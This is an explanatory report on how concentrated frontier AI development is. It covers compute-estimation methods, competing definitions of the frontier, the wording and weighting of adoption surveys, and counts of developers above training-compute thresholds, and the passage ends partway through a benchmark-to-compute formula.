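# Measuring How Concentrated Frontier AI Development Is

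## Who develops frontier AI, and who only uses it?

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable AI models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It takes enormous amounts of computing power and money, and few organisations attempt it. Using these models is much easier, and a hospital, a law firm or a student can do so without owning AI chips or having the expertise to train a model.

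Economists call an industry concentrated when a few firms hold most of its sales, output or resources. Whether AI fits that description depends heavily on which organisations one counts and what one measures. People who quote figures for "the AI industry" often mean different groups of organisations.

### From a training run to an end user

The chain begins with a developer, an organisation that trains an AI model. Frontier developers train foundation models, which are large models that learn from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from drafting contracts to writing software. During training, thousands of specialised chips pass data through the model and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or one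 multiplication. (FLOP measures an amount of work; chip makers quote speed, in FLOP per second.)

Many developers do not publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, and its guide to filling in missing figures, *Estimation*, gives two main methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed achieved in real training, typically 30 to 50%. ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip that performs 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% utilisation its training took about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The second method uses the model's design. For standard language models, the formula is 6 × parameters × tokens (word fragments) of training text × passes over that text. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023,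 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware method gives a similar result, 7.7 × 10^23, because Meta published the details. For GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports, and it treats estimates of that quality as accurate to within a factor of about 31.

Training compute leaves out the experiments that precede the final run, which take up most of a company's research computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* supports this with evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI also defines a model's training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model can appear in the database with a very large compute figure. The database lists the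 base model in a separate field, which anyone counting developers needs to check.

A cloud host runs a developer's model in data centres and sells access to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do this for Anthropic's models, so a customer may never deal with Anthropic. Some companies fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on legal data. In such arrangements, the developer supplies the base model and the computing power for fine-tuning, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise. Although fine-tuning is a form of training, these firms count as users when the question is who can build a frontier model. An application builder turns a model into a product, such as a contract checker. A deployer uses an AI system in its own products or operations, so application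 builders are deployers too. Individual users are at the end of the chain and make requests of the finished system.

In a hypothetical example, one developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on one training run, and the resulting model spreads as follows.

| Role | What it does | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | 1 |
| Cloud host | Runs the model and sells access | 2 |
| Fine-tuner | Trains it further on its own data | 10 |
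| Application builder | Sells a product that runs on the model | 100 |
| Business customer | Deploys one of those products | 3,000 |
| Individual user | Works with the product | 120,000 |

Each application has 30 business customers, each customer buys only one application, and 40 of its staff use it. A survey of the customers would find 3,000 "organisations using AI", all relying on a model from a single training run. If every application builder doubled its customers, the survey figure would double, but there would still be one developer. Half the builders could switch to a rival's model, making two developers, without changing the survey figure. Adoption surveys count the lower rows of the table, which can't be used to work out the number of developers in the top row.

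Real supply chains are messier. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched news articles, press releases and company blogs for links between organisations in AI. Starting from 36 model providers, they arrived at about 9,700 organisations. That ratio gives a sense of scale but does not measure concentration, since they chose the 36 themselves and searched only in English. They also found that roles overlap. OpenAI is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is one of the 36 model providers and also appears in the data as a customer for OpenAI's models, through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

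### What counts as the frontier

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions of "frontier AI", including the view that the term is hype, and concludes that none is generally accepted. Most definitions that can be used for counting are based on either a fixed amount of training compute or how close a model comes to the current leader.

A fixed compute threshold is easy to state, but it becomes less selective as more models pass it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels any model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", and some laws set higher thresholds. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

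A relative threshold moves as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examine one that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. However, its guide to the database's individual fields gives the cutoff as the top 5, so the boundary can be unclear even within one organisation's documentation.

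Closeness to the frontier can also be defined by capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul adopted a stricter definition that requires a model to match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rejects fixed thresholds and includes models that lead only in a specialised domain, as well as agents and robots that run on frontier models. Its definition is probably the closest match to the risks people worry about and the hardest to use for counting developers.

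The choice can change the membership list completely. Suppose there are four developers.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Months behind the leader in capability | Above 10^25 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Within a year of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^27 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 5 × 10^25 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
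| D | 2 × 10^25 | 20 | Yes | No | No |

Four developers count as frontier under the fixed threshold. Only A and B do by relative compute, and only A and C do by capability, because C has found a way to get more from less computing power. If A now completes a training run of 10^28 FLOP and the other developers do nothing, B drops out of the relative-compute group, leaving only A, while the fixed-threshold count stays at four.

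Lawmakers understandably like fixed compute thresholds, because a developer can work out before a training run whether it will cross one. A developer can tell whether a model is within a year of the leader only after testing it against everyone else's. But compute is a proxy for capability, and developers like C are the reason to be careful with it. In its work on computing power, Epoch AI (2026) includes both the developers with the most compute and ones with less compute that are still globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

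### Model, laboratory, company or group

The count also depends on the unit. A developer that releases five large models in a year adds five to a count of models but one to a count of developers. That difference is simple to handle, but corporate structure is harder to account for.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Google belongs to Alphabet. Cen and colleagues note that there is no standard answer to whether DeepMind should be counted under Google or Alphabet, and they merge all three under the name Google. Epoch AI's model database instead treats Google, Google Brain (a laboratory that later merged with DeepMind) and Google DeepMind as three separate organisations, so it can count the same corporate group as up to three developers.

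Google is far ahead of other firms in AI computing power if the whole company is counted, but it may not lead if only its AI lab, DeepMind, is counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, more than any other firm. This was roughly five million H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip). But about half of Google's AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic, and much of the rest goes to products such as advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts DeepMind's own use at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI's at about 1.7 million, with error ranges that overlap almost entirely, so it is unclear which used more.

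xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, is an awkward case for anyone tracking developers over time. It bought the social network X in early 2025 and merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX merges with Musk’s AI firm xAI as he pushes plans* (2026). In July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, it took the name SpaceXAI. A dataset that goes by names could record one developer leaving the industry and another entering, when the same laboratory had carried on throughout. Company accounts become harder to read as well. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives SpaceX's revenue as $18.67 billion and calls the company's financials complicated because of the merger. Anyone who used that total to work out a share of the AI market would be counting rocket launches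 and satellite internet.

SpaceX also rents chips to competitors of its own laboratory, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and that Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from October. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, whose team now develops models jointly with SpaceXAI. Epoch AI plans to add Cursor's computing power to SpaceXAI's and subtract what rivals rent. This seems right, but it means that what counts as "SpaceX" or "SpaceXAI" is not fixed from one year to the next.

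The best unit depends on the purpose. Brundage and colleagues want safety auditors to examine a company as a whole, because risk also comes from its security and decision-making, and because a model can do harm inside the company before any release. The corporate group makes more sense for studying competition, since two divisions with one owner have no need to compete. Individual models are enough for tracking trends in the size of training runs. Comparisons go wrong most easily when they mix units, for example by comparing OpenAI with all of Alphabet.

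### Four meanings of "concentrated"

Even after the frontier and the unit of analysis are defined, "concentrated" can mean that there are few developers, that their shares are very unequal, that the leader is far ahead in capability, or that a few firms control the inputs everyone needs. An industry can be concentrated in one sense but not another.

The number of developers matters most directly for safety oversight. A regulator can know five companies well but would struggle to know fifty. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate how many models their rules cover may fail to build the capacity to enforce them. But a few large companies can lobby together more easily, and Cen and colleagues list regulatory capture among their worries. A small group also leaves fewer alternatives if one company behaves badly.

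A market in which ten developers each have 10% of usage is very different from one in which a single developer has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. Both have ten developers, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, distinguishes them. Competition authorities care about the difference because a dominant firm can set prices and terms of access. Concentration also affects safety, since a flaw in a model with 91% of usage appears in most of the products on sale. And a company whose model answers most people's questions has some influence over what they read and believe.

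A lead in capability may not show up in either figure. If one of ten equal developers trains a model a year ahead of the rest and uses it only internally, its market share does not change. Yet it may be the only developer whose model can break into well-defended computer networks or speed up its research, which gives it political power even if it never sells the model. A large lead can help safety by giving the leader time to stop and test, which a developer with rivals a month behind may feel it lacks. It can also hurt safety, because outsiders have no comparable model with which to check the leader's claims.

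Companies further up the supply chain control the scarce inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so even a market with many equal developers could depend on a handful of cloud companies and chip makers. Cen and colleagues argue that whoever controls such a chokepoint can limit entry, and that a local failure there can spread through the whole system. Cloud services and model providers can also tie customers in by bundling tools with their main product; *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the resulting lock-in for firms downstream. Scarce inputs also limit the number of developers. Kumar and Manning calculate that if the largest training run takes half of all the compute used to train models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can. Governments can use the same chokepoints. For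 example, ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 depended on Nvidia getting permission to sell its H200 chip in China.

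## What do surveys of AI use count?

An adoption rate is the share of surveyed organisations that say they use AI. The rates cited at the end of 2026 range from 20% to 89%, largely because pollsters and statistics offices ask different people different questions.

Four regular surveys are the main sources. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents all American businesses with employees, except farms, and produces new data every two weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey of enterprises and publishes the findings in reports such as *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026). The consulting firm McKinsey runs an online survey of people in business around the world, and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report the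 latest round in *The state of AI in 2026*. The polling company Gallup asks American employees about their own work. In November, Kemp (2026) reported its most recent results in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the figures and method.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Date | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses of any size with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Reported December 2026 | 25% |
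| Eurostat | EU enterprises with 10 or more employees | Use of any of eight AI technologies | 2025 | 20% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | 1,719 people in 97 countries, on behalf of their organisations | Regular use in at least one business function | May–June 2026 | 89% |
| Gallup | 21,648 US employees, on their own behalf | Use at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |

The 25% comes from a tracker Goldman Sachs compiles from Census data, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*. The U.S. Census Bureau's own summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), puts the rate between 17% and 20% for December 2025 to May 2026, so adoption has kept rising since. In the EU, adoption rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). Rates differ widely between EU countries.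 The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* lists Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%. Gallup's sample size is from an Arabic-language news report, Okaz's *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم*.

### How the wording changes the answer

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully answer no. In November 2025, the Bureau replaced those words with "any of its business functions". The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and several universities.

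That is a rise of about 70%. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the rate under the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Changing a few words therefore raised the figure about as much as a year of real growth had, and a chart that joins the old series to the new one will show a jump in adoption that did not happen. Some Census staff disliked the change for this reason. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, from the corporate card company Ramp, an economist who worked on the survey objects that the change gives up the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. Ramp supported the new wording because it captures back-office work.

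Eurostat instead shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as machine learning, speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing or sales. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European relationship between production use and overall use to the United States, where 7% of firms reported using AI in production in early 2025. They predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, but only half that share reported any use in response to the new Census question.

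They considered two explanations for the remaining gap. The first is that Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees, but leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. The second is that people remember more tools when they see a concrete list than when they answer a single general question. In support of this, two special editions of the Census survey with longer lists of technologies and business functions found higher rates. The European ratio also may not hold in the United States. When applied to the October 2025 figure of 10% instead of the earlier 7%, the same method predicts 45%, which is even further from what the Bureau measured.

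A broad list also includes kinds of AI that have little to do with frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives facial recognition and autonomous robots among its examples. It reports that 20.2% of Irish enterprises used AI in 2025. The most common use was data mining, at 10.8%, ahead of generating natural language, at 9.3%. A bottling plant that uses a camera to spot cracked glass can count as an adopter in such a survey, even if the camera's software came from a small local supplier and has no connection to OpenAI or Google.

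Surveys also differ in how often someone must use AI to be counted. Gallup's 53% includes an employee who asked a chatbot for help three times last year. The share who use AI at least a few times a week is 32%, and 16% use it daily. All three figures come from the same people in the same month, so a writer can more than triple "AI use at work" by choosing a different one. McKinsey has changed its definition of AI use several times. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. From 2020 it needed only to have adopted AI in one function, and since 2025 that use has had to be regular.

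### Firms, employees and weights

The official American figure gives every business equal weight, so a bakery with four staff counts as much as a bank with 100,000. This is a sensible way to measure how many businesses have taken up AI, but a poor guide to what share of the workforce those businesses employ.

| Number of firms | Employees in each | Firm reports using AI | Employees in each who use AI |
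|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Yes | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | No | 60 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | No | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | No | 0 |

In a hypothetical group of ten firms with 1,000 employees, two firms report using AI, so the rate weighted by firm is 20%. Those two firms employ 550 people, so the rate weighted by employment is 55%. A survey of the employees themselves would find 230 users, or 23%, including 60 people who use chatbots on their own initiative at a firm that reports no AI use. These rates differ even though every answer is truthful. The rate by firm can also be higher than the rate by employment. If only the five smallest firms used AI, the rate would be 50% by firm and 5% by employment.

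Survey data show that large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) used a special edition of the Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The second figure means that the firms using AI employ about 32% of workers, many of whom may never use it themselves. In the Census Bureau's breakdown by size, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, which fits this pattern.

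Gallup also asks employees about their employers, and 49% say their organisation has integrated AI. Gallup mistakenly restates this as 49% of US organisations. A random sample of employees contains many people from large employers and few from small ones, so the result is closer to an employment-weighted rate. The Census Bureau's figure for businesses is about half as high. Gallup's result also depends on what employees know. Gallup added a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025 and warns that earlier results for this question are not directly comparable. Since 53% of employees use AI at work and 49% say their employer has integrated it, at least 4% use it without reporting any integration.

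Surveys of executives tend to produce higher rates still. A Bulgarian news article, *Парадоксът на 2026*, describes a survey by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of almost 9,000 directors and finance chiefs in seven countries. In the version revised in October 2026, 78% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the gap between another survey of senior executives and the official figures to weighting.

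### Who chooses to respond

McKinsey's 89% is the hardest of these figures to generalise from. Tinkoff and colleagues describe an online survey but not how McKinsey chose whom to invite, and people interested in AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. About 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, which very few businesses reach. Among respondents who use AI in their own roles, about 44% hold top executive posts. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP, which corrects for differences in response rates between countries but not for the surplus of large companies and AI enthusiasts.

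The survey is more useful for comparing groups within its sample. For example, 54% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue say they are scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. Year-on-year changes are also fairly informative, because McKinsey repeated its comparison of workforce expectations and outcomes using only the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and found the same pattern. But the headline rate rose only from 88% to 89% in that year, and has little room to rise further.

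Gallup's method is stronger on this point. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the national population by age, sex, education, race, ethnicity and region. People can still decline to take part, but they can't find the survey online and volunteer. The Census survey is the best of the four for estimating how many American businesses use AI, as long as comparisons start no earlier than November 2025.

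### Lists of "AI companies"

Governments and investors also count AI companies, and these counts can be mistaken for counts of AI developers. The British government's AI sector study identified more than 5,800 AI companies in the UK in 2024, up from about 3,200 two years earlier. The count includes "dedicated" companies, whose main business is AI, and "diversified" companies, which offer AI among other products or services. A start-up that sells a contract checker built on OpenAI's model can qualify, as can a consultancy with one AI team.

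Investment databases include companies based on the money they have raised. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted more than 1,000 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2024, using a database of private companies that had raised over $1.5 million. A company can be included without training a model, while Google DeepMind would not appear as newly funded because its money comes from its parent, Alphabet.

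These lists are useful for studying jobs, investment and regional growth, but they are a poor guide to who develops frontier AI. The number of companies listed can grow even as the number of frontier developers falls. For example, if two frontier developers merged and cut their prices, hundreds of new companies might start selling products based on the merged firm's model.

### Two economies with the same adoption rate

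Adoption rates do not show who trained the models in use. If 200 of the 1,000 firms in an economy use AI, the adoption rate is 20% whether two developers trained all the models and each supplies 100 firms, or twenty developers did and each supplies ten.

If one developer withdraws its model or raises its price tenfold, this affects half of all adopters in the first economy and 5% in the second.

Asking firms to name their supplier would help, but only if they know who trained the model. Suppose that eighteen of the twenty suppliers in the second economy had fine-tuned models from the other two. Firms would still name twenty suppliers, and the market would look diverse in the survey, even though every model would trace back to one of two developers, as in the first economy.

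Payment records have related problems. Ramp publishes an index based on its customers' payments to AI suppliers. But those customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and a payment to a cloud company may not reveal whose model ran on the servers. Payment records also omit the use of free chatbots and of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, when a firm runs them on its own machines.

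### American companies and Chinese models

Starting in April, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined why American companies were building on Chinese open-weight models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their report of 20 November, the committees' Republican chairmen concluded that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin.

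In March 2026, Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, released a coding model called Composer 2, which it said could perform comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anysphere later disclosed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Before that disclosure, a software firm using Composer 2 could have honestly named an American company when a survey asked about its AI supplier.

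Payment data can miss heavy use of a model. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American infrastructure. One assistant built this way handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told House committees that they had not paid or had commercial agreements with any Chinese developer. In a dataset of payments to model developers, Alibaba's share of Airbnb's spending would be zero.

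The chairmen also had some usage data. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warn that such data could "drastically understate" use of these models, since requests that a company handles on its own machines never pass through OpenRouter. That is true, but the data could also overstate their use. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in it either, and customers who use a routing service may care more about price than most.

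It is not known how common the practice is among American firms. The committees call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and chose them because of an existing interest in Chinese models. The committees were also arguing for a policy that included banning such models from federal systems. Their findings about the three companies are more reliable than their claim of wide use, because the findings draw on the companies' own documents and answers.

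In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen leading the inquiry accepted that companies may want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers". Chinese open-weight models are one such alternative, and they may make American businesses less dependent on a few American developers, even as the chairmen worry about dependence on China. Policy could reverse this quite quickly. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If it switched to the Grok models of its new owner, SpaceX, its customers would move from a Chinese developer's model to an American one.

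## How many organisations train the largest models?

By mid-2025, about twelve organisations had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP. One of them, xAI, had passed 10^26, and Anthropic may have too. Other published counts of AI developers reach as high as 72, because they include any organisation that sells a language model or says it is trying to build AI with general intelligence.

### Organisations that say they are building general intelligence

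*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first survey of active projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search three years later and found 72 projects across 37 countries, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published both surveys.

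Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that the 2017 search had missed, so the 60% rise in the count over three years does not show that the number of AGI projects grew by that much. They treat their own total as a lower bound because their search may have missed projects too.

Lists based on stated aims are long because any group can state an aim. A university group with a few researchers and hardly any AI chips could qualify if it was working towards general intelligence. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP requires far more resources. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Most of the 72 projects probably never had that much money.

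Organisations' stated aims are also not very reliable. Most corporate projects in the surveys did not mention profit as a goal, although many presumably had it as one. And some organisations train very large models without declaring any interest in general intelligence. For example, the Saudi oil company Aramco has a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which a search for AGI projects might well miss.

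### Organisations that release models

Most newer counts start from models that people can use. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts developers that focus on language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding, and reports 9 in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose much faster, from 22 to 453, so the average developer went from two or three models to almost ten. The brief does not mention a minimum size, so a developer with one small model seems to count as much as OpenAI. Only 8 developers offered a model with the best quality available at its price.

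The starting figure of 9 looks low. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, developed across 18 countries. Some were old or unrelated to language, such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and one international team can add several countries to the count. Even so, nine developers seem too few to account for 18 countries. The OECD's charts rely on data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and some of the rise since 2024 may reflect that company tracking more models.

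The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has a stricter filter and uses only the models that Epoch AI's database classes as notable. Epoch AI applies that label to a model that advanced the state of the art, collected more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to develop or was historically important. In 2025, 95 new models qualified. A chart of the organisations behind them lists 20, led by OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

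The full number of organisations is higher than the 20 on the chart. Those 20 have 90 models between them, so at least five models came from organisations not on the chart. The smallest entries on the chart have one model each, so if the chart shows the top 20, each organisation left out has at most one, and there are at least 25 organisations in total.

Stanford's count of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, while the OECD's count of developers has risen. Part of the fall may not be real, since Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database and recent papers have had little time to collect 1,000 citations. The two counts also differ because a company that enters the market with a decent but unremarkable model raises the OECD's count without affecting Stanford's.

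European regulators have their own unpublished list of general-purpose model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. That count excludes companies that had done either, so the AI Office must know of considerably more than 30 developers.

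### Organisations above a compute threshold

Selecting models by training compute produces much shorter lists. Epoch AI has published a list of 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, with a reason for including each one. The list stops in mid-2025. Grouping these models by developer gives twelve organisations.

| Developer | Models on the list | Highest published estimate (FLOP) | Model with that estimate |
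|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok-3 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | GPT-4.5 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | Llama 4 Behemoth |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | GLM-4-Plus |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Doubao-pro |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Mistral Large 2 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Nemotron-4 340B |
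| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Pangu Ultra |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Metabrain |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Inflection-2 |

The ranking understates OpenAI and Google because eight of their models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are listed without a compute figure. Some of these probably used more compute than the models in the table.

Two well-known Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had no models on Epoch AI's list, although Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025 and DeepSeek released 4. Both make competitive models with less compute.

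artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a post on a website about the EU's AI Act, gives an estimate of 11 providers above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. This is very close to twelve. However, the post does not explain where the number comes from. If it comes from Epoch AI's data, the agreement tells us little.

Only two models on the list have estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first in the dataset to pass that level, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its estimate is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model may be below 10^26.

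A relative threshold gives a number in between. To be within a factor of ten of Grok-3, a model needed at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Five developers had a model that large: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta and Google only just qualify on the published estimates, but Epoch AI chose the same five when it began publishing estimates of the top frontier developers' computing power use in September 2026.

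| Who is counted | Number | Date | Inclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI projects (Fitzgerald and colleagues) | 72 | 2020 | Works towards general intelligence, according to public information |
| AGI projects (Baum) | 45 | 2017 | Same approach, earlier search |
| Language-model developers (OECD) | 47 | April 2026 (9 in January 2024) | Focuses on language models for cognitive tasks |
| Companies questioned by the EU's AI Office (Mondaq) | More than 30 | August 2026 | Provides a general-purpose model, and has neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks |
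| Organisations with notable models (Stanford HAI) | 20 named, at least 25 in all | 2025 | Released at least one model that Epoch AI considers notable |
| Developers above 10^25 FLOP (Epoch AI's list, sorted by developer) | 12 | Mid-2025 | Has ever trained a publicly known model of that size |
| Providers above 10^25 FLOP (artificialintelligenceact.eu) | 11 | April 2025 | Provides a model above the EU's threshold |
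| Developers near the largest run (from Epoch AI's list) | 5 | Mid-2025 | Has a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3 |
| Top frontier developers (Epoch AI) | 5 | September 2026 | Epoch AI's own selection |
| Developers above 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI's list) | 1, perhaps 2 | Mid-2025 | Has trained a publicly known model of that size |

### How Epoch AI finds the models

Few developers announce that they have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI has to look for candidate models and estimate how much compute each one took to train.

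Epoch AI began with companies known to have enough chips to train the largest models. It went through all the recent releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looked more briefly at other developers in its database. The final list includes no Microsoft models, even though the company had enough chips.

Next, Epoch AI searched for developers it might have overlooked. A model that performs as well as one trained with 10^25 FLOP may have used a similar amount, so Epoch AI looked for models that matched or beat the lowest scores among three models known to be that large (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). It checked exams for AI models such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. It also checked Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For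 Chinese developers, it used two leaderboards that focus on China and set a slightly lower bar, considering any model that scored above models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Finally, it looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

Epoch AI tried to calculate each candidate model's training compute directly, from the hardware or the model's design. Where a developer had published too little for that, Epoch AI estimated the compute from benchmark scores.

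This works because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. The relationship usually follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in which scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. In its simplest form, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

where C is training compute, m is the point on the logarithmic scale at which a model scores 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Epoch AI fits a separate curve to each benchmark, using models whose compute it knows. It can then turn the formula around to get compute from a score:

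log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

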